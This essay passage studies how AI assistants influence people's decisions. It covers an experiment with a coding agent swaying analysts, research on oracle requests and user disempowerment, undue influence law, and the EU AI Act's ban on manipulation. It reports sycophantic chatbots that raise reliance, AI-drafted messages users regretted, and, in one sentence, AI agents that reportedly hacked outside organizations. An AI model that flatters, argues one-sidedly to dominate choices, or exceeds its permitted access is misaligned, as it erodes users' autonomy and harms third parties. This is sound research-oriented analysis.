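A person convinced by an argument would also repeat it. Under Hills's test, someone understands a conclusion if she can explain it in her own words and apply the reasons to a new case. The near-verbatim answers are some evidence that participants couldn't do the first, but the trial didn't test the second. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

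The measures of reliance partly solved this problem by comparing how often people follow good and bad advice. That comparison wasn't possible here because both options were defensible, so neither was bad advice. An analyst who weighed the agent's case carefully and one who accepted it to save time would contribute equally to the 72 points.

Going along was arguably sensible, provided the analyst warned the board that its decision depended on which method she used. If two methods are equally good in general, she loses nothing by using the one her colleague prefers, and arguing about it wastes the client's money. The board needed the warning because the choice of method could put the estimate on either side of its threshold.

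The agent's competence may also have encouraged people to defer. Eleven other analysts chose to work without it, and six of them made methodological or coding errors that invalidated their results, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The eleven also took longer, a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. Because they chose to work alone, the agent may not account for the whole difference. Still, someone who sees an agent write sound code has good reason to trust its coding. They may then extend that trust to its preference between two defensible methods, where coding skill matters much less.

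A further experiment could keep the agent's preference but vary the reasons it gives. One group's agent would only state which option it favored, a second group's would argue for that option, and a third group's would state a preference but give the best case for both sides. If the flip rate stayed near 72 points without any arguments, the analysts would mostly be deferring to the agent. If it fell sharply when they heard both sides, one-sided argument would explain much of the effect. The researchers attribute the agent's influence to its making the case for only one option, and they suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first.

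### How far the result extends

The experiment had only fifty people, who made four choices each. That was enough to show a large effect on the analytical decisions, where the lower end of the confidence interval is 60 points, but not enough to settle whether the agent directly affected the final recommendation.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results, and registering late gives less protection. It would be difficult to produce a 72-point effect by choosing a convenient analysis, but the borderline results on the recommendation are easier to doubt.

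The setting probably made the agent more influential. The client was fictional and the data synthetic, so a poor recommendation would harm nobody. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and just under a third had no more than two years' professional experience in analysis. Someone who had studied farms for twenty years might have firm views about whether yield per hectare is a good measure. The 38 cases where analysts had taken a side suggest that having a view doesn't protect much against the agent's influence, but a view formed during an hour's work on an unfamiliar subject may be easier to give up than one formed over a career.

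The agent also had instructions to take a side, unlike the donation chatbot studied by Maier and colleagues. The 72 points therefore show how much influence an agent can have when it argues honestly for a preference. An agent that mostly adapts to its user could have far less. Claude's consistent choices without an assigned preference show that it has leanings it could pass on, but not how strongly it would argue for them.

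### What a longer experiment would have to estimate

The trial lasted about an hour, but the worry about autonomy mainly concerns years of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out what a longer experiment should estimate. They reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes as they get used to an algorithm.

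They define four effects by comparing people with different histories of assistance at the same point in time. The following percentages of good decisions after a year are invented.

| History of assistance | Good decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Has it now for the first time | 80% |
| Has had it all along | 76% |
| Had it all along until now, and has just lost it | 62% |

The *immediate effect* compares first-time users with people who have never had assistance, and here it is a gain of 10 points. The *habituation effect* compares long-term users with first-time users, and is a loss of 4 points. Their sum is the *global effect*, a gain of 6 points from always having assistance rather than never having it. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost assistance with those who never had it. It is a loss of 8 points, which would be evidence that using the algorithm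 had weakened people's own abilities.

A trial that measured only the global effect would show a 6-point improvement but not the other changes. Randomly giving each person help with some decisions and not others can be more misleading, because people then make their unaided decisions after adapting to the algorithm. If someone makes good decisions 78% of the time with help and 66% without it, the algorithm appears to add 12 points, partly because it has made that person worse at deciding alone.

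Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people have assistance throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. They developed it for algorithms that give a single recommendation and don't change during the trial. Most generative AI doesn't fit that description, though Wang and Baiocchi think the same concepts apply.

Researchers studying dominance could use this design to track the flip rate as well as the quality of decisions. If the flip rate were 50 points among new users and 72 among people who had used the assistant for a year, habituation would have added 22 points. A falling flip rate, like a falling weight of advice, could mean either that users had become more independent or that they had absorbed the assistant's usual preferences. Taking the assistant away could help distinguish the two, because users who had absorbed its preferences would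 keep making the choices it usually favors.

Such an experiment would be ethically problematic if the assistant secretly took random sides in someone's important decisions for a year, because this would interfere with the autonomy the experiment was meant to measure. Participants could agree in advance to let the assistant occasionally choose its preference at random, but only between options they had already judged acceptable. But knowing about the arrangement might make them more cautious, and the most important choices would be the hardest to include.

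Measuring one person's flip rate would also take many decisions. If Dana followed her assistant's randomly assigned preference in 86% of twenty decisions, the margin of error on her flip rate would be about 30 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 185 decisions, all similar enough to average together.

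## How much everyday deciding runs through one assistant

Records of everyday use can show how often people ask an AI system to settle a question for them, and whether they do this more than they used to, though they can't give a flip rate.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied about 68,000 messages from public collections and another 140,000 that 52 people donated from their own chat histories. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) People use an AI as an oracle, in the paper's sense, when they treat it as an authority on a subjective personal question, such as whether to leave a partner.

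### Asking for a verdict or for help in reaching one

The typology covers four tasks. The first two concern what a person believes, and the last two concern what she does. In each task, she can ask the AI to make the judgment or ask for help while making it herself. The table applies the eight resulting roles to Dana.

| Task | Hands over the judgment | Keeps the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why am I so nervous about moving?" | Contextualizer: "What are common reasons for being nervous about a move?" |
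| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Is it selfish to leave my parents?" | Deliberator: "How do different people see moving away from parents?" |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "What are some ways to approach this choice?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write my resignation letter." | Editor: "Make my resignation letter shorter." |

A language model assigned the labels. On a test sample it agreed with human experts more than 70% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the eight roles and "not applicable". Cheng and colleagues left out messages in which people only described their feelings or circumstances, because it's unclear from the wording whether the writer wants a verdict.

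The public messages came from WildChat, which contains conversations with ChatGPT from February 2023 to May 2024, and ThoughtTrace, which contains conversations that 1,058 people had with various models in 2026. Even after a first filter had removed clearly impersonal messages from WildChat, only 18% of the rest fitted one of the eight roles, compared with 38% of the messages in ThoughtTrace.

Among those, people who wanted to understand or judge something asked the AI for the verdict over 90% of the time. About 45% of requests about choices asked it to choose, and a little over half of requests about writing asked it to supply the content. The 90% figure is probably less alarming than it looks, because it counts questions like "Why do I keep procrastinating?" as handing over the judgment, and most people would ask a friend for ideas in the same way.

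### The trend since 2023

In WildChat, requests to interpret and to evaluate made up a growing share of the personal questions, while requests for possible approaches declined. The trend was stronger in the donated histories, which run from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of personal questions in which users handed over the judgment rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.80 with time. Requests for a decision and for an interpretation both grew.

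The rise in oracle requests is less certain as a share of all donated messages. That share went from 7.3% in the first three-month period to 13.0% in the last, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The first period contains 82 messages from three people, so 7.3% is about six messages. The last contains 23,714 messages from all 52 donors, including roughly 59 oracle requests per donor. Much of the growth in the number of oracle requests comes from people using AI more for everything.

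Between September 2024 and August 2026, the odds that a message about work or learning contained a request for a decision rose by about 35% a year, but messages about relationships showed no such rise. Requests for the AI to write something became less common in both areas, so people weren't handing over every kind of task more often.

Cheng and colleagues can't fully separate changes in people's habits from changes in the models or in who was using them, but an experiment with 1,015 people suggests that the models matter. For three weeks, participants talked regularly with a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them or one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the one that did neither. The rate also rose over the three weeks with the flattering chatbot. Oberman models this kind of process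 mathematically, with the fraction of a person's behavior that follows advice growing with use.

### What people believed about their own use

Before seeing any analysis, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. Across the group, asking for a decision came fourth in the self-reports and first in the records. Asking for considerations on different sides came second in the self-reports and second to last in the records.

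Thirty-five donors expressed surprise afterwards. Twenty-five said their use of AI in general was about right, and 23 said it was more than they wanted. Nineteen planned to rely on AI less for judgments and decisions. One donor wondered whether they were giving their own autonomy to ChatGPT.

Some of the donors' discomfort may come from seeing their messages sorted under "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", since few people would like to find most of theirs under the first heading. The labels may also account for part of the gap between memory and record. Under the typology, "make a plan for this evening" counts as asking for a decision, but the person who typed it may reasonably remember asking for suggestions. Still, an error this large is a good reason not to measure reliance by self-report.

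Counting requests doesn't measure influence either. In another experiment, 520 people discussed a decision of their own with an AI. Some knew it was an AI, and others thought it was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages in the first group and 11% in the second, but people's leanings shifted by about the same amount in both. People who made at least one such request shifted more than those who made none, but they may have been more open to persuasion from the start.

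### Conversations that could lead people away from their own values

Many requests for a verdict are harmless. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for those that might be harmful in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Deference alone doesn't count. Losing a skill counts only if she needs it to see her situation accurately, judge what matters to her or act on it.

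A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the *potential* for these outcomes. For actions, they rated a conversation moderate if the user regularly handed over significant but isolated decisions, and severe if she handed over many decisions in different areas of life.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, which concerned beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The kinds that concerned value judgments and actions were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. These averages include software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. Fewer than 1% of software development conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

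Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%), people seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted, then expressed regret with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

This is probably an underestimate, because it includes only people who expressed regret in the same conversation. It would miss the most thorough cases, in which a person's values shifted along with her actions and left her with nothing to regret. However, people also regret messages they write unaided, and it is impossible to tell from the transcript whether someone would have sent a similar message without the assistant.

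Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, including within the most affected subjects, though the researchers acknowledge that this might reflect changes in who was leaving ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with such potential, but less often than average where there were signs that they had acted against their values. Approval at the time may therefore be a poor guide to what people later stand by.

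The 13% in the donated messages and the 0.076% here count very different things, so they don't conflict. If Dana asked "Should I take the job?" once, she would add to the first figure but probably not to the second, even if the answer determined her choice.

### Following advice after the conversation

Neither set of records reliably shows whether people followed the AI's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people directly in a randomized trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The trial was run largely by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its sample of 2,302 people was representative of the UK population.

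Each participant talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The instructions to the model varied in how cautious and concrete its advice should be, and in some groups it also had personal information about the participant. The ninth group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

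In the groups that had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice about careers less often (65%) than advice about health (73%). Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it. The stakes of the advice made no detectable difference, although the researchers didn't assign them at random.

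The 75.6% may include people who would have done the same thing without the AI's advice, such as someone who already planned to go to bed earlier, so it isn't the share of decisions that the AI determined. The 16-point gap between the groups compares advice about a problem with advice about a hobby, so it doesn't show what people would have done without advice. Researchers could test what the advice changed by randomly varying what the AI recommended. They could also ask people who had the same problem but received no advice whether they had started going to bed earlier anyway.

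People may also misremember whether they followed advice, or say they did because they think the researchers expect it. Participants were more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which suggests they weren't only doing what they had already intended. They may also have assessed the advice critically. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

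People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who had discussed a hobby, but there was no difference at the follow-up. Those who followed the advice had improved more than those who didn't. The same was true in the hobby group, so the personal advice had no visible benefit of its own. Participants had only one conversation and saw only responses that had passed an added safety filter, so the trial can't establish what years of advice would do to someone's well-being, let alone her autonomy.

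### What a chat log leaves out

Dana's log would contain her questions, the 90 and the summary of the employer's website, but not the friend. It would mention her savings only if she had brought them up. A log records only one source, so someone who read nothing else would see only that one.

The 13% is a share of messages to AI, not of decisions, so it can be the same for people who rely on AI very differently. Suppose two women each send 100 messages a month, 13 of which ask for a decision. One asks what to cook and which film to watch, and takes anything serious to her sister. The other asks about her job, her marriage and her health, and talks to nobody else. The trend is ambiguous too. If both women's figures doubled, we couldn't tell from the logs whether they were consulting other people less or asking about things they used to decide by habit.

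A log also doesn't show what the person would have done without the advice, and neither does the typology. If Dana asks only for a list of vacancies, the typology classifies her request as one that leaves the judgment to her, although the assistant's choice of what to list may determine much of her decision.

An investigator could learn about the other sources from a diary or a survey. News researchers have done this for years to learn how much one news owner could sway voters who also get news elsewhere.

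### Prat's index of media power

Andrea Prat's index of media power turns the attention share, *a*, into votes. (For Dana's assistant, *a* was six hours in ten, or 60%.) Prat (2014), in *Can we measure media power?*, asks how large a defeat an owner could turn into a victory by reporting dishonestly. In the simplest version, where each voter takes in very little news, the owner's power is proportional to

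*a* / (1 − *a*)

Suppose each voter remembers a single news item, and 18% of voters remember one from the owner's outlets and vote as it suggests. The other 82% get honest news, and 39% of them prefer the owner's candidate. The candidate receives 18% + 0.82 × 39%, or about 50% of the vote. If all the news had been honest, the candidate would have lost by 61% to 39%, so the owner has overcome a margin of 22 points. This matches the ratio of the two groups of voters, 0.18/0.82, which is about 0.22. Prat's figure for News Corp, which owned Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, was 0.22 in 2012.

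Prat chose the assumptions to give an upper limit on an owner's power. In the model, the owner wants one candidate to win and doesn't care about profit or reputation. Voters take what they hear at face value and don't abandon a source when it becomes biased. A regulator can't know an owner's motives or voters' reactions in advance, but can at least ask how bad things could get. Prat also adjusted the model to match evidence on how much Fox News had changed votes. In that version, 91% of voters are immune to manipulation, and the estimates of power are about a tenth as large.

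The election formula doesn't transfer well to one person. For Dana it gives 0.6/0.4, or a margin of 150 points, but a margin can't exceed 100. Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute has a simpler and more useful version, in which each voter is naive with probability *m*. A naive voter follows one of her sources at random, so the chance that a given source sways her is *m* times its share of her attention. If Dana is certain to be naive, the assistant has a 60% chance of swaying her. If *m* is 9%, as in the Fox News version, the chance is about 5%. Nobody knows *m* for AI advice, and nobody could work it out from a record of her hours.

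The assistant's influence on a single decision could exceed even the 60%. Prat assumes that equal time yields equal information, for lack of evidence on how sources differ. This may be a tolerable approximation over a whole electorate, but Dana could have spent most of her six hours comparing removal companies and made up her mind in the ten seconds it took to read the 90. In that case, an assistant with 1% of her attention could have given decisive advice.

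Attention share captures whether anyone else was in a position to contradict the assistant, which a chat log can't show. This matters if autonomy requires independence.

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe group decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, which are sets of members who can together settle a choice. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and whether humans or AIs belong to them. They define the end state as a single minimal coalition that decides everything.

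### When several sources are really one

Dana's attention share also depends on what counts as a separate source. Kennedy and Prat (2019) compared news sources in 36 countries without data on hours, so they gave equal weight to every source a person used. The table shows the assistant's share when sources are weighted by hours and when they are weighted equally.

| How the sources count | Share by hours | Share by number of sources |
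|---|---|---|
| Assistant, friend and website separately | 60% | 33% |
| Website as part of the assistant | 80% | 67% |
| Friend too, because he had asked the same assistant | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows cover the same week of Dana's and differ only in how they treat the website that the assistant had summarized. Prat meets a similar difficulty with Facebook, where a person's own choices, her friends and a secret algorithm together select the news she sees. He advises great caution in interpreting Facebook's share.

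The better count for Dana depends on the kind of error. If the assistant had misstated the salary given on the pages she opened, she could have caught the mistake, because the assistant couldn't change the words on those pages. The website was an independent source for that kind of error, so 60% is the fairer figure. But if the summary had left out the page about short-term contracts, she might never have looked for it, so 80% is closer for omissions.

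Prat adds together the attention shares of outlets that belong to one company, because one owner could direct them all. When UK regulators reviewed a proposed merger between the broadcaster Sky and 21st Century Fox, they noted that the news provider ITN had a large share of attention but consisted of three channels with separate editorial control. Treating the three channels as if one editor ran them would have overstated ITN's power.

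Companies can build different AI products on one underlying model, which can make their common source harder to see. Suppose Dana had divided her six hours equally between a general assistant, a budgeting app and a job site's chatbot. Each would have an attention share of 20%, and none would seem to dominate. If all three ran on the same model, that model would account for 60% of her attention.

Agreement between such products is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each of three products correctly answers whether a salary covers the cost of living in a city 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three give the same answer, that answer is right about 93% of the time. If they always make the same errors, their shared answer is right only 70% of the time, so checking all three is no better than checking one.

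Real products probably fall in between. A model can have stable leanings, as the coding agent did in the trial with data analysts, but products built on it can have different instructions and use different information, a little like ITN's separate editors.

Whether to count them as one source therefore depends on where a distortion might come from. If the job site set its chatbot to favor employers who advertise there, the budgeting app could still warn Dana that she couldn't afford the rent. If the model itself tended to overvalue salary, all three might push her the same way. A survey would probably miss this, because Dana could list every app she used without knowing which model each one ran on.

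## How the law decides that an advisor or a system overbore a decision

For more than two centuries, courts have been judging whether one person dominated another's decision, and they do it without estimating anyone's share of the causes. Under the English doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a gift or contract if someone obtained it through influence that left the other person's choice less than free.

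The House of Lords gave the leading modern account of undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls described two forms. The first, now called actual undue influence, is open pressure, such as unlawful threats. The second arises from a relationship in which one person has such a hold over another that he can take unfair advantage without any visible persuasion. Lawyers often call this presumed undue influence, because claimants usually prove it with the help of a presumption. For both forms, judges ask how the person came to intend what she did, and whether it is fair to treat her consent as an expression of her free will. Lord Nicholls thought no more precise test was possible.

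### Gifts to a sisterhood and a neighbor

Allen (2022) recounts *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), in which the Court of Appeal first separated the two forms of undue influence. The claimant had joined an Anglican sisterhood, taken a vow of poverty and accepted a rule of obedience. She then gave the sisterhood money and railway stock from her inheritance. Members couldn't seek outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent. The claimant left in 1879 and in 1885 sued to get her gifts back.

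The trial judge found no undue influence. He gave most weight to the start of the relationship, when she had learned the rules and had advice from her brother, a barrister. The Court of Appeal looked instead at her situation when she made the gifts. It found that nobody had pressured her and that the Mother Superior hadn't profited personally. But it held that the sisterhood hadn't shown that the gifts were free of its influence, largely because she had lacked independent advice. She still lost, because she had waited six years after leaving to make her claim.

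One of the judges, Lord Justice Lindley, considered what would have happened if an independent person had told her that her vows weren't legally binding. He concluded that "it is impossible to say what she might or might not have done". Estimating the sisterhood's causal share would require an answer to that question, but the court decided the case without one.

A person who alleges undue influence must normally prove it. The burden of proof shifts to the other party once she shows that she placed trust and confidence in him (or that he had gained ascendancy over her), and that the transaction calls for an explanation because ordinary motives don't readily account for it. In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, she doesn't have to prove the trust. Marriage isn't one of them, since there is nothing strange about a wife giving her husband substantial benefits.

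Lord Nicholls thought the law would invite ridicule if it presumed undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. The second condition prevents this by requiring that the transaction need a special explanation. For example, judges automatically presume that a doctor has influence over a patient, but a patient who takes whatever her doctor of twenty years prescribes is doing nothing that needs such an explanation.

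The recipient usually rebuts the presumption by showing that the person had independent advice. Such advice isn't always enough, because someone can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another's influence. It isn't strictly necessary either, but a recipient who can't show any has a weak case.

In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, had given £297,005 to Susan Osborn, a neighbor who brought him meals and did his shopping. The gift was his own idea, and he had raised it several times over about a year. The trial judge found that he had acted freely and without pressure from her, but the Court of Appeal set the gift aside. Nobody had advised Pritler or told him how much he was giving away, that it was nearly 92% of his liquid assets, or that cashing in his investments would leave him with a tax bill of almost £50,000. Lord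 Justice Ward quoted a textbook's statement that "the problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence."

### California's list of signs

A California statute that took effect in 2014 defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*). To decide whether it occurred, judges must consider four factors. The table gives some of the statute's examples and what an investigator might look at in Dana's case.

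| Factor | Examples in the statute | Possible evidence about Dana |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's vulnerability | Illness, emotional distress, isolation, dependency | Whether she had anyone but her friend to ask |
| The influencer's apparent authority | Being a health or legal professional, a spiritual adviser or an expert | Whether she regarded the assistant as an expert on jobs |
| Tactics | Controlling access to information, affection, haste, secrecy | What the assistant left out when it summarized the employer's website |
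| Fairness of the result | Economic consequences, departure from what the victim had intended | Her pay and costs in the new city, and her move from 40 to 80 |

The last row includes something like the weight of advice, because a large departure from a person's earlier intentions counts as evidence. But under the statute, an unfair result isn't enough by itself to prove undue influence. Quinn and Heisler (2019), in *Undue Influence*, explain that no factor has more weight than another and that a judge can find undue influence even when some factors are absent. Two judges could therefore agree on all the facts about Dana and reach different verdicts.

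The statute wouldn't necessarily govern a dispute over her employment contract. According to *Establishing a Conservatorship Based Upon Undue Influence*, California has three definitions of undue influence. The statute's definition applies in probate matters, and a separate section of the Civil Code covers contracts.

### What the public finds objectionable

Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, tested when people regard everyday influences as undue. Each American respondent read one short scenario and rated how objectionable, manipulative and welcome the influence was on 100-point scales.

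In one scenario, with 403 respondents, a man sways the respondent to vote against a mayor. He either offers reasons or doesn't, and is either a close friend with the same worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview is unknown. In the other, with 428 respondents, a phone app gets the respondent to eat more healthily. It either sends messages with reasons or flashes images of healthy food too briefly to notice. A health center recommended the app, and the respondent either is confident of sharing the center's aims or has never used the center.

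| Change in the scenario | Fall in "objectionable" rating, voting | Fall in "objectionable" rating, eating |
|---|---|---|
| The influence comes with reasons | About 30 points | About 14 points |
| The source is trusted and shares the person's outlook | About 14 points | About 22 points |

These figures come from doubling the study's regression coefficients, each of which is half the difference between conditions. In a follow-up with 382 people, a shared worldview lowered the rating by about 15 points and familiarity by about 8. In the eating scenario, respondents found hidden images from a trusted center somewhat less objectionable than reasons given openly by an unfamiliar one.

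The influence on the person's behavior was supposed to be equally strong in every version of a scenario, so the respondents' judgments changed although the causal share didn't. English courts treat trust as a reason to look more closely at a transaction, but the respondents found influence from a trusted source more acceptable.

Both reactions make some sense, because a friend with the same aims is less likely to mislead someone but could do so more easily. The scenarios told people that the source shared their outlook, whereas in real life they would have to work that out, and a sycophantic chatbot might seem to share the outlook of everyone it talks to.

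### The European ban on manipulative AI

The rules described so far developed around people who influence each other. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act applies directly to AI systems. It bans systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques with the aim or result of "materially distorting the behaviour" of people, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

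According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the distortion must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The phrase "would not otherwise have made" brings back the counterfactual test that the judges in *Allcard* avoided. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 make that test easier to meet by requiring only a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behavior and the harm. Similarly, under European consumer law it is enough that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision. An experiment could supply such evidence. If an assistant had a flip rate of 72 points among people like Dana, a regulator would have good grounds for thinking the assistant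 could have changed her decision, even without knowing whether it did.

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer may be a poor benchmark when a system tailors its messages to each person. A regulator might then need an experiment in which the system tailors its messages to each participant.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, although the guidelines make an exception for incidental effects if the company took suitable precautions. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Cumulative effects also count, which could matter for a system that people use every day.

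Ordinary persuasion remains legal. An AI system may appeal to people's emotions if it does so openly and gives accurate information. The ban also doesn't cover a system that makes false statements by mistake, provided its maker has warned users that this can happen. If Dana's assistant had accidentally misstated the salary after such a warning, she could have made a badly misinformed decision without anyone breaking this rule.

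For subliminal techniques, the guidelines also cover influence on people's values and opinions. This criterion comes closest to the case of the employee who gradually came to want promotion above all. But the Future of Privacy Forum considers it highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply.

The ban has been in force since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are non-binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The maximum fine for breaching a newly added ban in Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

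Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Because this first enforcement test wasn't about manipulation, it is still unclear how much evidence a regulator would need to show that an assistant had materially distorted someone's decision.

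### How judges manage without a measurement

Judges in undue influence cases rely on facts that witnesses and documents can establish, such as who trusted whom, how large the gift was and whether the giver could talk to anyone else. These facts indicate where influence would be easy to abuse and hard to detect, but they don't measure it. The court then leaves it to the person who benefited to explain what happened.

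Shifting the burden this way would be useful with AI systems, because a company knows what instructions it gave its assistant and can test how the assistant's advice affects thousands of users. Dana has only her own transcript, which shows neither. But the conditions in Article 5 don't shift the burden this way, so they may be harder to use than the older doctrine.

The available remedy also affects what a court needs to know. In an undue influence case, the court usually undoes the transaction, so it has to decide whether the gift or contract should stand, but not how much each party contributed to causing it. A fine under the AI Act could deter a company from manipulating its users, but it wouldn't give Dana her old job back.

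The House of Lords also introduced a safeguard that applies before anyone complains. Whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to ensure that she understands the risks. It can ordinarily rely on confirmation from a solicitor who has advised her. It doesn't have to find out whether her husband has pressured her, because Lord Nicholls thought such inquiries neither practical nor desirable. Lawyers for the wives called the existing system a charade because the advice was often perfunctory. Lord Nicholls accepted that the steps would not eliminate undue influence.

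An AI company could adopt a similar safeguard by having its assistant suggest that a user facing a major decision first talk to someone who hasn't consulted the assistant. The company could do this without knowing how much the assistant had influenced the user. But if users learned to dismiss the suggestion, it would protect them no better than a solicitor's perfunctory advice.

### Three versions of Dana's decision

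Suppose Dana would have refused the job if the assistant had rated it at 20, so its advice was decisive. The table shows how the tests might apply when the assistant has no stake in her decision and when the employer secretly controls the assistant. The California row uses the statute's factors only as an illustration.

| Test | No stake, good job | Employer in control, good job | Employer in control, job that leaves her in debt |
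|---|---|---|---|
| Was the advice decisive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| English presumption of undue influence | No, ordinary motives explain her choice | Probably not, for the same reason | Probably, if trusting the assistant counts as trusting the employer |
| Signs on California's list | Perhaps authority | Authority and secrecy | Authority, secrecy and an unfair result |
| EU ban on manipulation | No, there is no manipulative technique | Probably not, without significant harm | Possibly, if the debt is a significant harm |

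The advice is equally decisive in all three versions, so the legal differences between them come from who controlled the assistant and how the job turned out. In the second version, Dana could still try to prove that the employer abused her trust, because English law doesn't require the transaction to have been bad for her.

In the third case, the employer might answer that she had discussed the offer with her friend. A court would then have to decide whether the friend's advice had freed her from the assistant's influence. It would have little reason to think so if the friend had asked the same assistant.

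### Dependence on a well-meaning advisor

A critic could object that these rules are a poor model for judging autonomy because they target exploitation. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence means influence that someone has misused. California's definition requires an inequitable result, and the European ban requires both a manipulative or similar technique and significant harm. Suppose Dana spends ten years asking one honest assistant where to work, whom to marry and how to treat her illnesses, and always follows its advice. If each choice is sensible and nobody takes advantage of her, none of these rules is likely to apply.

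The English cases partly answer this objection. The Mother Superior had not pressured anyone and, on the trial judge's findings, neither had Osborn. The Court of Appeal said that the gift would have failed even if Osborn's conduct had been unimpeachable. Allen describes an Australian case, *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna*, that goes further. A follower of the Hare Krishna movement gave away her family home after reading religious texts, although the recipients had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching. The court found undue influence even though it saw no sign of exploitation.

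But all these cases began with a large gift. If the woman in *Allcard* had owned nothing, a court would have had no transaction to set aside, even if she had obeyed the Mother Superior for the rest of her life. Her obedience mattered to the judges only because it helped explain how she lost her property. One of them, Lord Justice Bowen, thought that people under the most complete religious influence remained "perfectly free to act upon it" when disposing of their property.

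Courts have good reason to be cautious here, because when they cancel a decision on the grounds that the person wasn't independent enough, they may override something she wanted. Pritler had died before the trial without a will, and his next of kin were three cousins. If the trial judge was right about his wishes, the ruling took the money from the person he had chosen. A court that treated every habit of following advice as suspect would override people's wishes far more often.

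This caution explains why the law ignores most dependence, but it doesn't show that the dependence is harmless. Courts also tend to examine one transaction at a time, whereas a theory like Oshana's concerns who has authority over a person's whole life. The requirement of independent advice is probably the easiest part of the doctrine to apply to Dana's ten years with her assistant. An investigator could ask whether she was free to consult people who didn't rely on the assistant, whether she did so before her most important choices, and whether she ever decided differently as a result.
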